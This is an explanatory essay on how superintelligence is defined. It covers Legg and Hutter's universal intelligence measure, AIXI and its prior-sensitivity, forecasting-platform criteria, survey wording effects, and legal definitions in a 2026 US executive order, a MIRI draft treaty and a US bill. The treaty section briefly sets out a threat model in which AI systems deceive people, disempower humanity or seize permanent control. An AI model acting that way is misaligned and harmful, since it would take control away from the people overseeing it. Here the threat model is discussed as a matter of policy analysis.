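| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575. B scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so B is more intelligent by this measure, although A scores perfectly in the simplest environment.

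The measure penalises narrow systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argued that it would score lower than a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter derived their measure from Hutter's earlier description of AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. No one could run AIXI as a program, but its definition is exact and has three parts.

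AIXI starts by giving every computable environment a probability based on the weight 2^(−K). These initial probabilities form the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences. AIXI then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. In the toy case, the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 correspond to probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Suppose AIXI sees a green light, which has a 10% chance of appearing in environment 1 and an 80% chance in each of the others. The probabilities become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, making environment 2 the most probable.

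AIXI plans by considering every possible future course of actions, observations and rewards, weighting each by the probability it currently assigns, and taking the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries something new when the information is worth more than the reward it might give up. Suppose it has ten turns to open one of two doors. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door has a 40% chance of always giving 1 and a 60% chance of always giving nothing. Opening the left door every time gives a total of 5. If AIXI tries the right door once and then keeps to whichever door is better, its expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.7, so it tries the right door. If it had only one turn, it would open the left door, because 0.5 is more than the right door's expected 0.4.

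AIXI starts with only the assumption that its environment is computable, and it has to learn everything else.

*From AGI to ASI* explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment, just as A beats B in environment 1 of the toy case, so it is wrong to describe AIXI as optimal in every environment, as people sometimes do.

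Legg and Hutter gave an example of this. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, asks a player "Yes or no?" for each one, and hands over the note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have settled on "yes", but in that round the stranger shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but "yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

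### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer on which all the programs run. If another reference machine needs one more bit to describe environment 2 of the toy case, the complexities become 1, 3 and 3, and the weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. A then scores 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.55, and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. A is now the more intelligent agent, although both agents earn the same rewards as before.

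Switching between these machines can change the weights greatly, even though a standard theorem shows that it changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorem holds because any of these machines can run another's programs with the help of a translation program. The weights depend exponentially on complexity, so if the translation program is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

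For sequence prediction, the choice of reference machine matters much less, because it changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that agents lack this guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" from a reference machine that makes one kind of environment very simple to describe. In that environment, an agent that ever departs from a particular policy gets zero reward forever. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it.

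Suppose that, in the two-door example, AIXI believes there is a 60% chance that opening the right door even once will end all rewards. The expected reward for opening it is 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 5 for staying on the left. AIXI therefore stays on the left for all ten turns and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. In a task that rewards predicting the next bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that is right only a third of the time, while guessing by coin toss would be right half the time.

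Leike and Hutter drew three conclusions about the intelligence score:

- An AIXI built on a bad reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure.
- An ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a rigged measure whose maximum is close to 1. The rigged measure puts, say, 99% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward.
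- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine makes it almost the most intelligent policy possible.

They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also examined Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but they proved that every other policy is too.

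Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. For practical purposes, people could agree on a simple machine, as they agreed on the length of a metre. But switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

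Others object to the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. If an agent won't mostly face simple environments, giving them more weight rewards the wrong skills.

### Where on the scale does superintelligence begin?

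Universal intelligence is a continuous scale with AIXI at the top and no threshold where superintelligence begins. Every agent scores above 0 and below 1, because some computable environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others give none.

Using the best human's score as the threshold would bring back the comparison that the measure was meant to avoid, and nobody knows what that score would be. Legg and Hutter speculated that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

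If the threshold were instead a score just below AIXI's, an agent could pass it by following a lookup table. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score when rewards in the distant future count for little. One such agent stores AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table, follows the table, and then repeats a single action forever. With a large enough *k*, it passes any threshold below the maximum, even though it does nothing intelligent after step *k*. The table would be far too big to build, but that doesn't disqualify the agent under Legg and Hutter's definition, since they explicitly don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

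The scale is also hard to interpret because complex tasks carry so little weight. Suppose the shortest program describing chess and an opponent is 1,000 bits long. The task's weight is then 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so a machine that went from hopeless to perfect at chess without otherwise changing would gain at most that much. The tasks people care about most, such as running a hospital, presumably have even longer descriptions. Two machines could therefore have almost identical scores but differ greatly in what they can do.

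*From AGI to ASI* suggests comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. This helps because environments that don't fit the data lose most of their weight, while those that resemble our world gain weight. The comparison then depends on the training data, which for today's language models is mostly human writing.

### Leaving out tasks that nobody cares about

Most computable environments interest no one. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards the agent whenever its action differs from the previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down" forever. Their measure gives simple environments like this far more weight than medicine or law.

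*From AGI to ASI* discusses limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A less drastic option is to keep every environment but give more weight to the interesting ones, for example by choosing a different reference machine. Leike and Hutter's results show how much this choice can change the ranking. But evaluators would still have to agree on a list of interesting tasks, just as they must agree on a list for any definition based on "most tasks".

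AIXI is also not necessarily the best system on a restricted list of tasks. A specialised system, such as a large neural network, may outperform it on a particular set of benchmarks. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is only guaranteed to overtake the specialised system eventually, as the set of tasks becomes broader.

### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

No program can compute the exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If someone finds a 500-bit program for an environment, the environment's complexity is at most 500 bits. To prove that no shorter program works, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, but some of those programs may run for ever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do (the halting problem).

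Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, which nobody can check in full, so in practice they look for many particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. On this view, researchers should improve their tests of intelligence without changing the definition.

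They also outlined a test in which evaluators would generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. The test would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time, so that a short program that takes a billion years to run would no longer count as simple. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

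José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, shows that this kind of substitute can work. Test-takers continue letter sequences graded by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that it tests only prediction, since nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

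AIXI also has computable approximations that improve with more computing power. The brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence, and like AIXI, they are sensitive to the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents one computable variant, AIXItl, from taking any action.

### An agent that can't imagine itself

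In the classical theory, agent and environment are separate programs that exchange messages. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It can't consider that its own hardware is part of the world and might break, or that an agent it interacts with is another AIXI. If it does interact with another AIXI, its predictions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate with experience.

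Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, each try to predict the other, and Ann adds Bob's strategy to her list of hypotheses. Her predictions change, so she plays differently. Bob now has to add Ann's new strategy to his list, which changes how he plays, and Ann's list is out of date again.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a way out of this loop. Its agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The programs that describe these universes can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what such an agent would predict. Because the oracle's answers depend on programs that consult the oracle, it wasn't obvious that the answers could be consistent, but the paper proves that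 a consistent set exists. The agents' hypotheses therefore include universes that contain such agents.

This repairs the theory, but the programs can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per step, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An older construction, the reflective oracle, allows unlimited planning. Both rely on information that no program can compute, and Meulemans and colleagues note that their definitions may still depend on the reference machine.

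The embedded agent can also behave differently from the classical one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Classical game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent can cooperate with its copy because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. If the two ideal agents disagree about the best move, it is open to dispute which of them should define the top of the intelligence scale.

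### What DeepMind uses the measure for

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter helped write, describes its use of their score as "not literal". It doesn't calculate any system's score, and it sets its threshold for superintelligence by comparison with large teams of human experts.

The paper uses the score as background for discussing how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence. Because intelligence is a continuum on this view, the paper doesn't have to draw exact lines between the two. AIXI provides an upper limit, so researchers can study superintelligence by reasoning from that limit as well as by extrapolating from today's systems.

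This is a reasonable use, but it can't support claims about how far apart two scores are. The paper says that what matters is a significant difference in score between AGI and superintelligence, but nobody can check whether there is one. The theory does show that human performance has no special place on the scale, but not how far above it a machine could get in practice. The paper compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly explain how to build a modern engine.

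## How do forecasters turn the word into a question that can be settled?

A forecast that gives superintelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2035 can be checked only if people can tell in 2035 whether it exists. Universal intelligence doesn't help because it has no threshold for superintelligence. Forecasting platforms therefore give each question resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the outcome. On one such platform, Metaculus, volunteers earn points for accurate predictions.

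### Metaculus's rules for superintelligence

In the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), written by the user casens, forecasters estimate the time between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Under the question's rules, an AI is superintelligent if it can match or surpass the best humans in the relevant field at any task that humans could do in 2021.

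The rules give examples of tasks but no complete list. The AI should be able to rank among the top professionals in e-sports and physical sports, prepare and serve food, provide psychotherapy, make discoveries worthy of a 2021 Nobel Prize, create original art, and design software and AI systems at a professional level. Fixing the year at 2021 serves the same purpose as DeepMind's 2010 baseline. Human experts can't raise the bar by using ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

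The AI that stops the clock may delegate tasks to machines it designs, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, even if neither robot could do the other's job. The rules are stricter for the weak AGI that starts the clock. It must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't qualify.

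The AI qualifies if it can learn or invent the capacity to do any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and the resources that similar AIs have at the time, so it doesn't need every skill in advance. Goldfeder and colleagues also count what a machine can learn, but set no time limit. The seven-day limit is harder to apply to physical tasks, because designing a football robot in a week is much easier than building one, and the rules don't specify which counts.

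A machine that only equalled the best human at every task would pass, although Bostrom's 1998 definition requires it to be "much smarter" than the best human brains. But "any task" is stricter than Bostrom's "practically every field", since a single failure would disqualify the machine.

The question resolves according to "widespread media and historical consensus", so no one has to run a test. Two people discussing a bet on it disagreed about what that means. One objected that media consensus doesn't require anyone to automate anything. The other replied that the definition points to the full automation of human work. Both have a point, because the consensus may not match the definition. Journalists won't check whether a machine can serve food as well as the best waiter in the world, so they might declare superintelligence when a system makes a series of great discoveries, even if it fails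 half the tasks on the list.

Forecasters' median answer was 42.2 months in November 2024, when casens's question had 283 participants. It fell to 29.9 months by July 2025 and was 32.6 in October 2025. The uncertainty is much larger than these changes. In July 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years, and forecasters gave a 12% chance that the gap would exceed 50 years. A companion question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligent "oracle", a machine that only has to answer questions. Its median was 21 to 22 months in autumn 2025.

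Adding this gap to the expected date of weak AGI can give a date that is much too early if long delays are possible at both stages, because the median of a total isn't always the sum of the medians. In October 2025 the expected date was September 2027, so adding 32.6 months would give mid-2030. But suppose two waiting times are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10 years. Each has a median of 2 years. The nine possible totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, so the median total is 11 years, rather than the 4 years you get by adding the medians.

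### A margin measured in human ability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sets a margin by which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform the best humans. In its December 2025 model, at virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

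Chess shows how this works, because rating differences predict results. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2,400 and the best human 2,800. The best human, with a 400-point lead, should score about 91% against the median professional. An ASI would need a rating of 3,600, which is 800 points above the best human, and should score about 99% against that person.

Most tasks have no rating system, so the result depends on how one measures the lead. If the median professional needs 40 hours for a job and the best human needs 10, the best human's lead can be measured as 30 hours or as a factor of four.

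| Measure of the lead | Best human's lead | What an ASI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 30 hours | To save 60 more hours on a 10-hour job, which is impossible |
| Jobs finished in 40 hours | 4 instead of 1, a lead of 3 | 10 jobs, or 4 hours per job |
| Ratio of speeds | 4 times as fast | Two further steps of the same size, or 16 times as fast: 37.5 minutes |

The definition therefore needs a scale for every task. It still has an advantage over Chojecki's formula, since testers can't inflate the margin by adding more tasks of the same kind. But if the best professionals in a field are barely better than the median, a machine that is barely better than the best passes, even if everyone in the field is bad at the job.

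The same model has four milestones before ASI:

- An *automated coder* can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its entire coding staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research and development.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* leads the best human researcher at the company by twice that person's lead over the median researcher.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

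The order reflects Good's argument, since the group expects automated research to speed up every later step. In the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company first automates most of its research and then builds a superhuman AI researcher.

TED-AI is close to what Metaculus calls superintelligence, because both require only that an AI equal the best humans. The main difference is that Metaculus also includes sport, cooking and other physical work. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every technical development and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, if one uses Metaculus's rules and the other is waiting for the AI Futures Project's ASI.

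### Eight families of definitions

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort the definitions that forecasters use into eight families in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND.

Three of the families concern work and the economy. An AI qualifies if it can do most economically valuable work, if it can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, or if it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two concern cognitive ability, and require either TED-AI or a match for a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. Two concern research, and require either an AI that automates nearly all AI research, and so speeds up its own improvement, or one that does original science at expert level. The last concerns autonomy, and requires a system that sets and pursues complex goals without being told how.

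None of these defines superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because none requires a large lead over the best humans. TED-AI comes closest. The self-improvement definitions describe a way of reaching superintelligence, and a machine could meet them while remaining worse than people at law or medicine. The Industrial Revolution standard, usually called "transformative AI", doesn't require a machine to outperform humans at all. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that AI could meet this standard by complementing human workers.

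Forecasts can also refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American factories, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The lag may be shorter for AI because software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

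### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that a question's wording affects the dates forecasters give. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every *occupation*.

| Median date for a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
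|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Difference | 104 years | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the second question can't have been about deployment, although some respondents may have read it that way. Perhaps people think of coding and translation when they hear "task", but of nurses and plumbers when they hear "occupation".

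An earlier survey, from 2016, has a similar inconsistency. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2061, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2066 as the median date for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Respondents answered different subsets of the questions, so the medians could conflict without any individual contradicting themselves. But they can't both be good forecasts, since machines can't outperform humans at every task before they can prove those theorems.

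Sarma and colleagues report that the way a survey asks for the date shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the milestone is the same.

The phrase "high-level machine intelligence" also refers to two different milestones. Some surveys use it for the "every task" milestone, but in the surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, it meant carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues use both meanings, and in one passage they attribute the easier one to the 2023 survey.

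Forecasters can disagree even when they answer the same question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, and experts dated "advanced AI" using the same criteria. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave 2060 and the experts 2046. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

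### Which dates are about superintelligence?

Most published forecasts give dates for AGI rather than superintelligence. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for a stronger version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050.

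That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the date by which they would consider it more likely than not is after 2050.

| Forecast | Exact milestone | Date | Is it about superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weak AGI: passes several tests that a typical college-educated person can pass | August 2028 | No |
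| Metaculus, July 2026 | AGI: passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Only without a margin, and compared with ordinary workers |
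| casens, October 2025 | Equals the best humans of 2021 at any task | 32.6 months after weak AGI | Yes, but without a margin |
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, in a detailed scenario | End of 2027 | Yes, but it is one scenario and not a median forecast |

The three forecasts of around 2047 agree by coincidence, since their milestones have little in common. People nevertheless quote such dates as if they were interchangeable. In discussing when superintelligent AI might come, *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gives 2047 as the median expert date, with a 10% chance by 2027. Those are the AI Impacts figures for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. It also gives 2033 as Metaculus's estimate, which matches the date Sarma and colleagues report for Metaculus's AGI question. A reader would conclude that forecasters expect superintelligence in the early 2030s,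 when they had only predicted a system that passes a set of tests for AGI.

### Grading the definitions

If different definitions give different answers about the same machine, someone has to choose between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a procedure for this. It grades a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Test:** competent people could agree on whether a system passes.
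- **Breadth:** the definition requires success across different domains, and nobody can choose the domains after seeing the results.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Standard:** it specifies whom or what the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains if a system is judged to meet it, who certifies that judgment, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The audit does not grade the definition, because a definition can be sound even if a company has a financial interest in it.

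| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans on a set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most economically valuable work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches an educated adult on psychological tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
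| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The paper then applies these definitions to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the first family of definitions could support the claim, and only if the tasks were chosen favourably. The last three families did not support it, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers on a large scale. The psychological tests also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require it to match the adult across the whole range of abilities, and the systems had large gaps in long-term memory.

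The procedure would work for superintelligence, but the grades would not apply. The two highest-graded families of definitions are good at identifying human-level ability but nearly useless above it, because they rely on tests that people can pass. Once a system gets every answer right, such a test can't distinguish a machine slightly better than a person from one a thousand times better.

Under these criteria, Metaculus's rules would probably get a high grade for breadth and another for the standard, since they specify the best humans of 2021. They would get a lower grade for the test, which depends on media consensus, and a mixed one for stability, because the year is fixed but journalists may come to use the word differently. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI also has a clear human standard, but it has no list of tasks and no agreed scale for measuring the lead. Other graders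 might disagree with all of these judgments. One person chose the definitions and graded them, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether independent graders would reach the same results.

The author also designed the criteria for public decisions, such as whether a contract or regulation should take effect. Forecasters may reasonably care more about whether a definition describes something with a measurable trend, and people who want an early warning may accept some false alarms.

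### A precise question or a faithful one

The easiest criteria to check are narrow. Metaculus's original rules for weak AGI require a system to pass a kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. A system could do all this and still be unable to run a small shop. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrow criteria like these are probably why dates on forecasting platforms are earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

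Adding harder tests helps only up to a point. The criteria for Metaculus's stronger AGI question, as Alvin Ånestrand describes them, include a Turing test, robotics, an exam in many academic subjects (MMLU) and a set of programming problems (APPS). In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, people bet play money on whether the first system to pass will deserve to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, although so little was bet that this is hardly more than a few people's opinion. They worry that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass. The market's creator will settle the question by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, even though the criteria were supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

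Even a modest prediction can be less precise than it looks. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed ten predictions about AI, including one that an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, taking about 112,000 steps. That is strong evidence for the prediction if playing well means finishing the game, but if efficiency matters, we would need to know how many steps a ten-year-old takes.

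Another approach is to leave AGI undefined and ask people whether it has arrived. One Manifold market does this through monthly polls. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. The polls always produce an answer that follows the ordinary meaning of the word, but voters can change what they mean by it from month to month. The XPT included a question about when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. One careful judge may be more consistent than a crowd, but this method works only while he is alive and willing to answer.

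A question that stays close to the idea of superintelligence may never be settled. Nobody can check every task that humans could do in 2021, and if observers keep finding exceptions, the consensus that Metaculus requires may not form. The Metaculus question stays open until 2150 and is due to resolve by 2200, so few of today's forecasters can expect to see the result. For its long-run questions, the XPT used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to think carefully now, but agreement between the groups can't show whether either is right.

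Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting earlier milestones. One example is the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which roughly means that a company no longer needs any human programmers. That is fairly easy to recognise. Forecasters can then separately predict the time from there to superintelligence, but they still have to define superintelligence to score that second forecast.

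## How do laws, treaties and companies define superintelligence?

A badly worded law can ban harmless software or leave a dangerous machine legal. Two imaginary systems help to compare the legal definitions. One is an ordinary spam filter, which nobody would call superintelligent. The other, "the specialist", far surpasses every human expert in biology and in hacking but is mediocre at everything else. It is not superintelligent under Bostrom's definitions, which require superiority in virtually all fields, but a government might worry about it more than about many machines that meet those definitions.

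### The US order that renames AI

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. The order's stated reason is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The newspaper attributes the change to AI's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. Croxton (2026) had pointed out a week earlier, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that the new name was already a technical term.

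For now, the order gives SI the meaning that federal law already gives AI, and it doesn't claim that AI has crossed Bostrom's threshold. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, that meaning covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A spam filter qualifies because people give it the objective of removing junk mail, it predicts which messages are junk, and its decisions change what appears in the inbox. The specialist qualifies too, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them. It might exclude a machine that pursues only its own goals, because the objectives have to come from humans.

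This meaning is supposed to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. He also had to assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, and propose matching changes to other laws. There is no public report that Kratsios delivered a proposal, but he may have done so privately. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public.

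The opening section is hard to base a definition on because it describes systems by their effects on people. They amplify human ingenuity and help Americans achieve what was previously impossible. A system can do this without outperforming anyone. A program that suggests promising experiments to chemists might qualify even if it were a much worse chemist than they are. The spam filter would presumably not qualify, since it automates one small task.

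Only Congress can change the legal definition of AI. Arnold & Porter explain that a change could alter which products fall under the laws that rely on it. New bills also use the current definition, including *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill.

The order has little effect on companies because it imposes no duties on them. But in late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC would probably have to weigh costs and benefits in a formal process before adopting a binding rule, and companies could challenge the rule as a violation of free speech. Under such a rule, a listed company that makes spam filters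 might have to describe them to investors as superintelligence.

### Defining superintelligence by danger

In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The statement describes superintelligence in roughly the usual sense, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is precise enough for a petition, because signatories know roughly what they oppose. But a law with the same wording would not cover an AI that outperforms humans only in a specialist field, and a company could not use it to determine when to stop development.

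A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with a conventional description of ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But Article II of the treaty defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

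A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines both approaches. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI is an artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. This also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by shipping a system with restrictions that users could easily remove. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

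| Definition | Is the spam filter superintelligent? | Is the specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434, for now | Yes | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |
| Draft treaty, Article II | No | Only if it could destroy humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, breadth test | No | Probably not |
| Sanders and Casar, danger test | No | Only if it could disempower humanity |

The breadth test only requires a system to match humans, so the bill would classify AGI as superintelligence and ban it. The summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match or how many domains make up a "broad range", and a company facing the ban would argue about both.

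Whether the specialist passes the danger tests depends on its abilities outside its two fields. It could design a deadly virus, but destroying humanity would also require getting someone to make and release it, and probably a lot of planning and deception. A system that is mediocre at those things might fail. If a terrorist group asked it for the design and did the rest, the system arguably would not be an ASI under Article II, because the group would be carrying out the plan. Scher and colleagues consider such misuse a serious but separate risk. They think humanity would probably survive it, whereas AI systems acting on their own could take control permanently.

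Article II applies whatever a system's goals are, so a system that could destroy humanity but never would is still an ASI. This makes sense if, as Scher and colleagues argue, nobody can tell with any certainty how an AI will act in situations that differ from its training. If the definition exempted systems with good goals, inspectors would have to identify which systems those were.

The treaty calls this definition operational but doesn't provide a test. The only conclusive way to find out whether a machine could destroy humanity is to let it try. Evaluators could safely test for some of the necessary skills, for example by asking the machine to break into a simulated power grid, but they would still have to judge whether those skills would be enough to destroy humanity.

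### Why regulators use computing power as a proxy

To prevent superintelligence, a government has to act before the machine exists. If a definition depends on what a machine can do, such as outperform human experts, nobody can check whether the machine meets it until someone has built it, which is too late.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do. They therefore limit a proxy, the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate this number in advance, and inspectors can check it because training the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

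| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by both US and Chinese inspectors, and only approved techniques |
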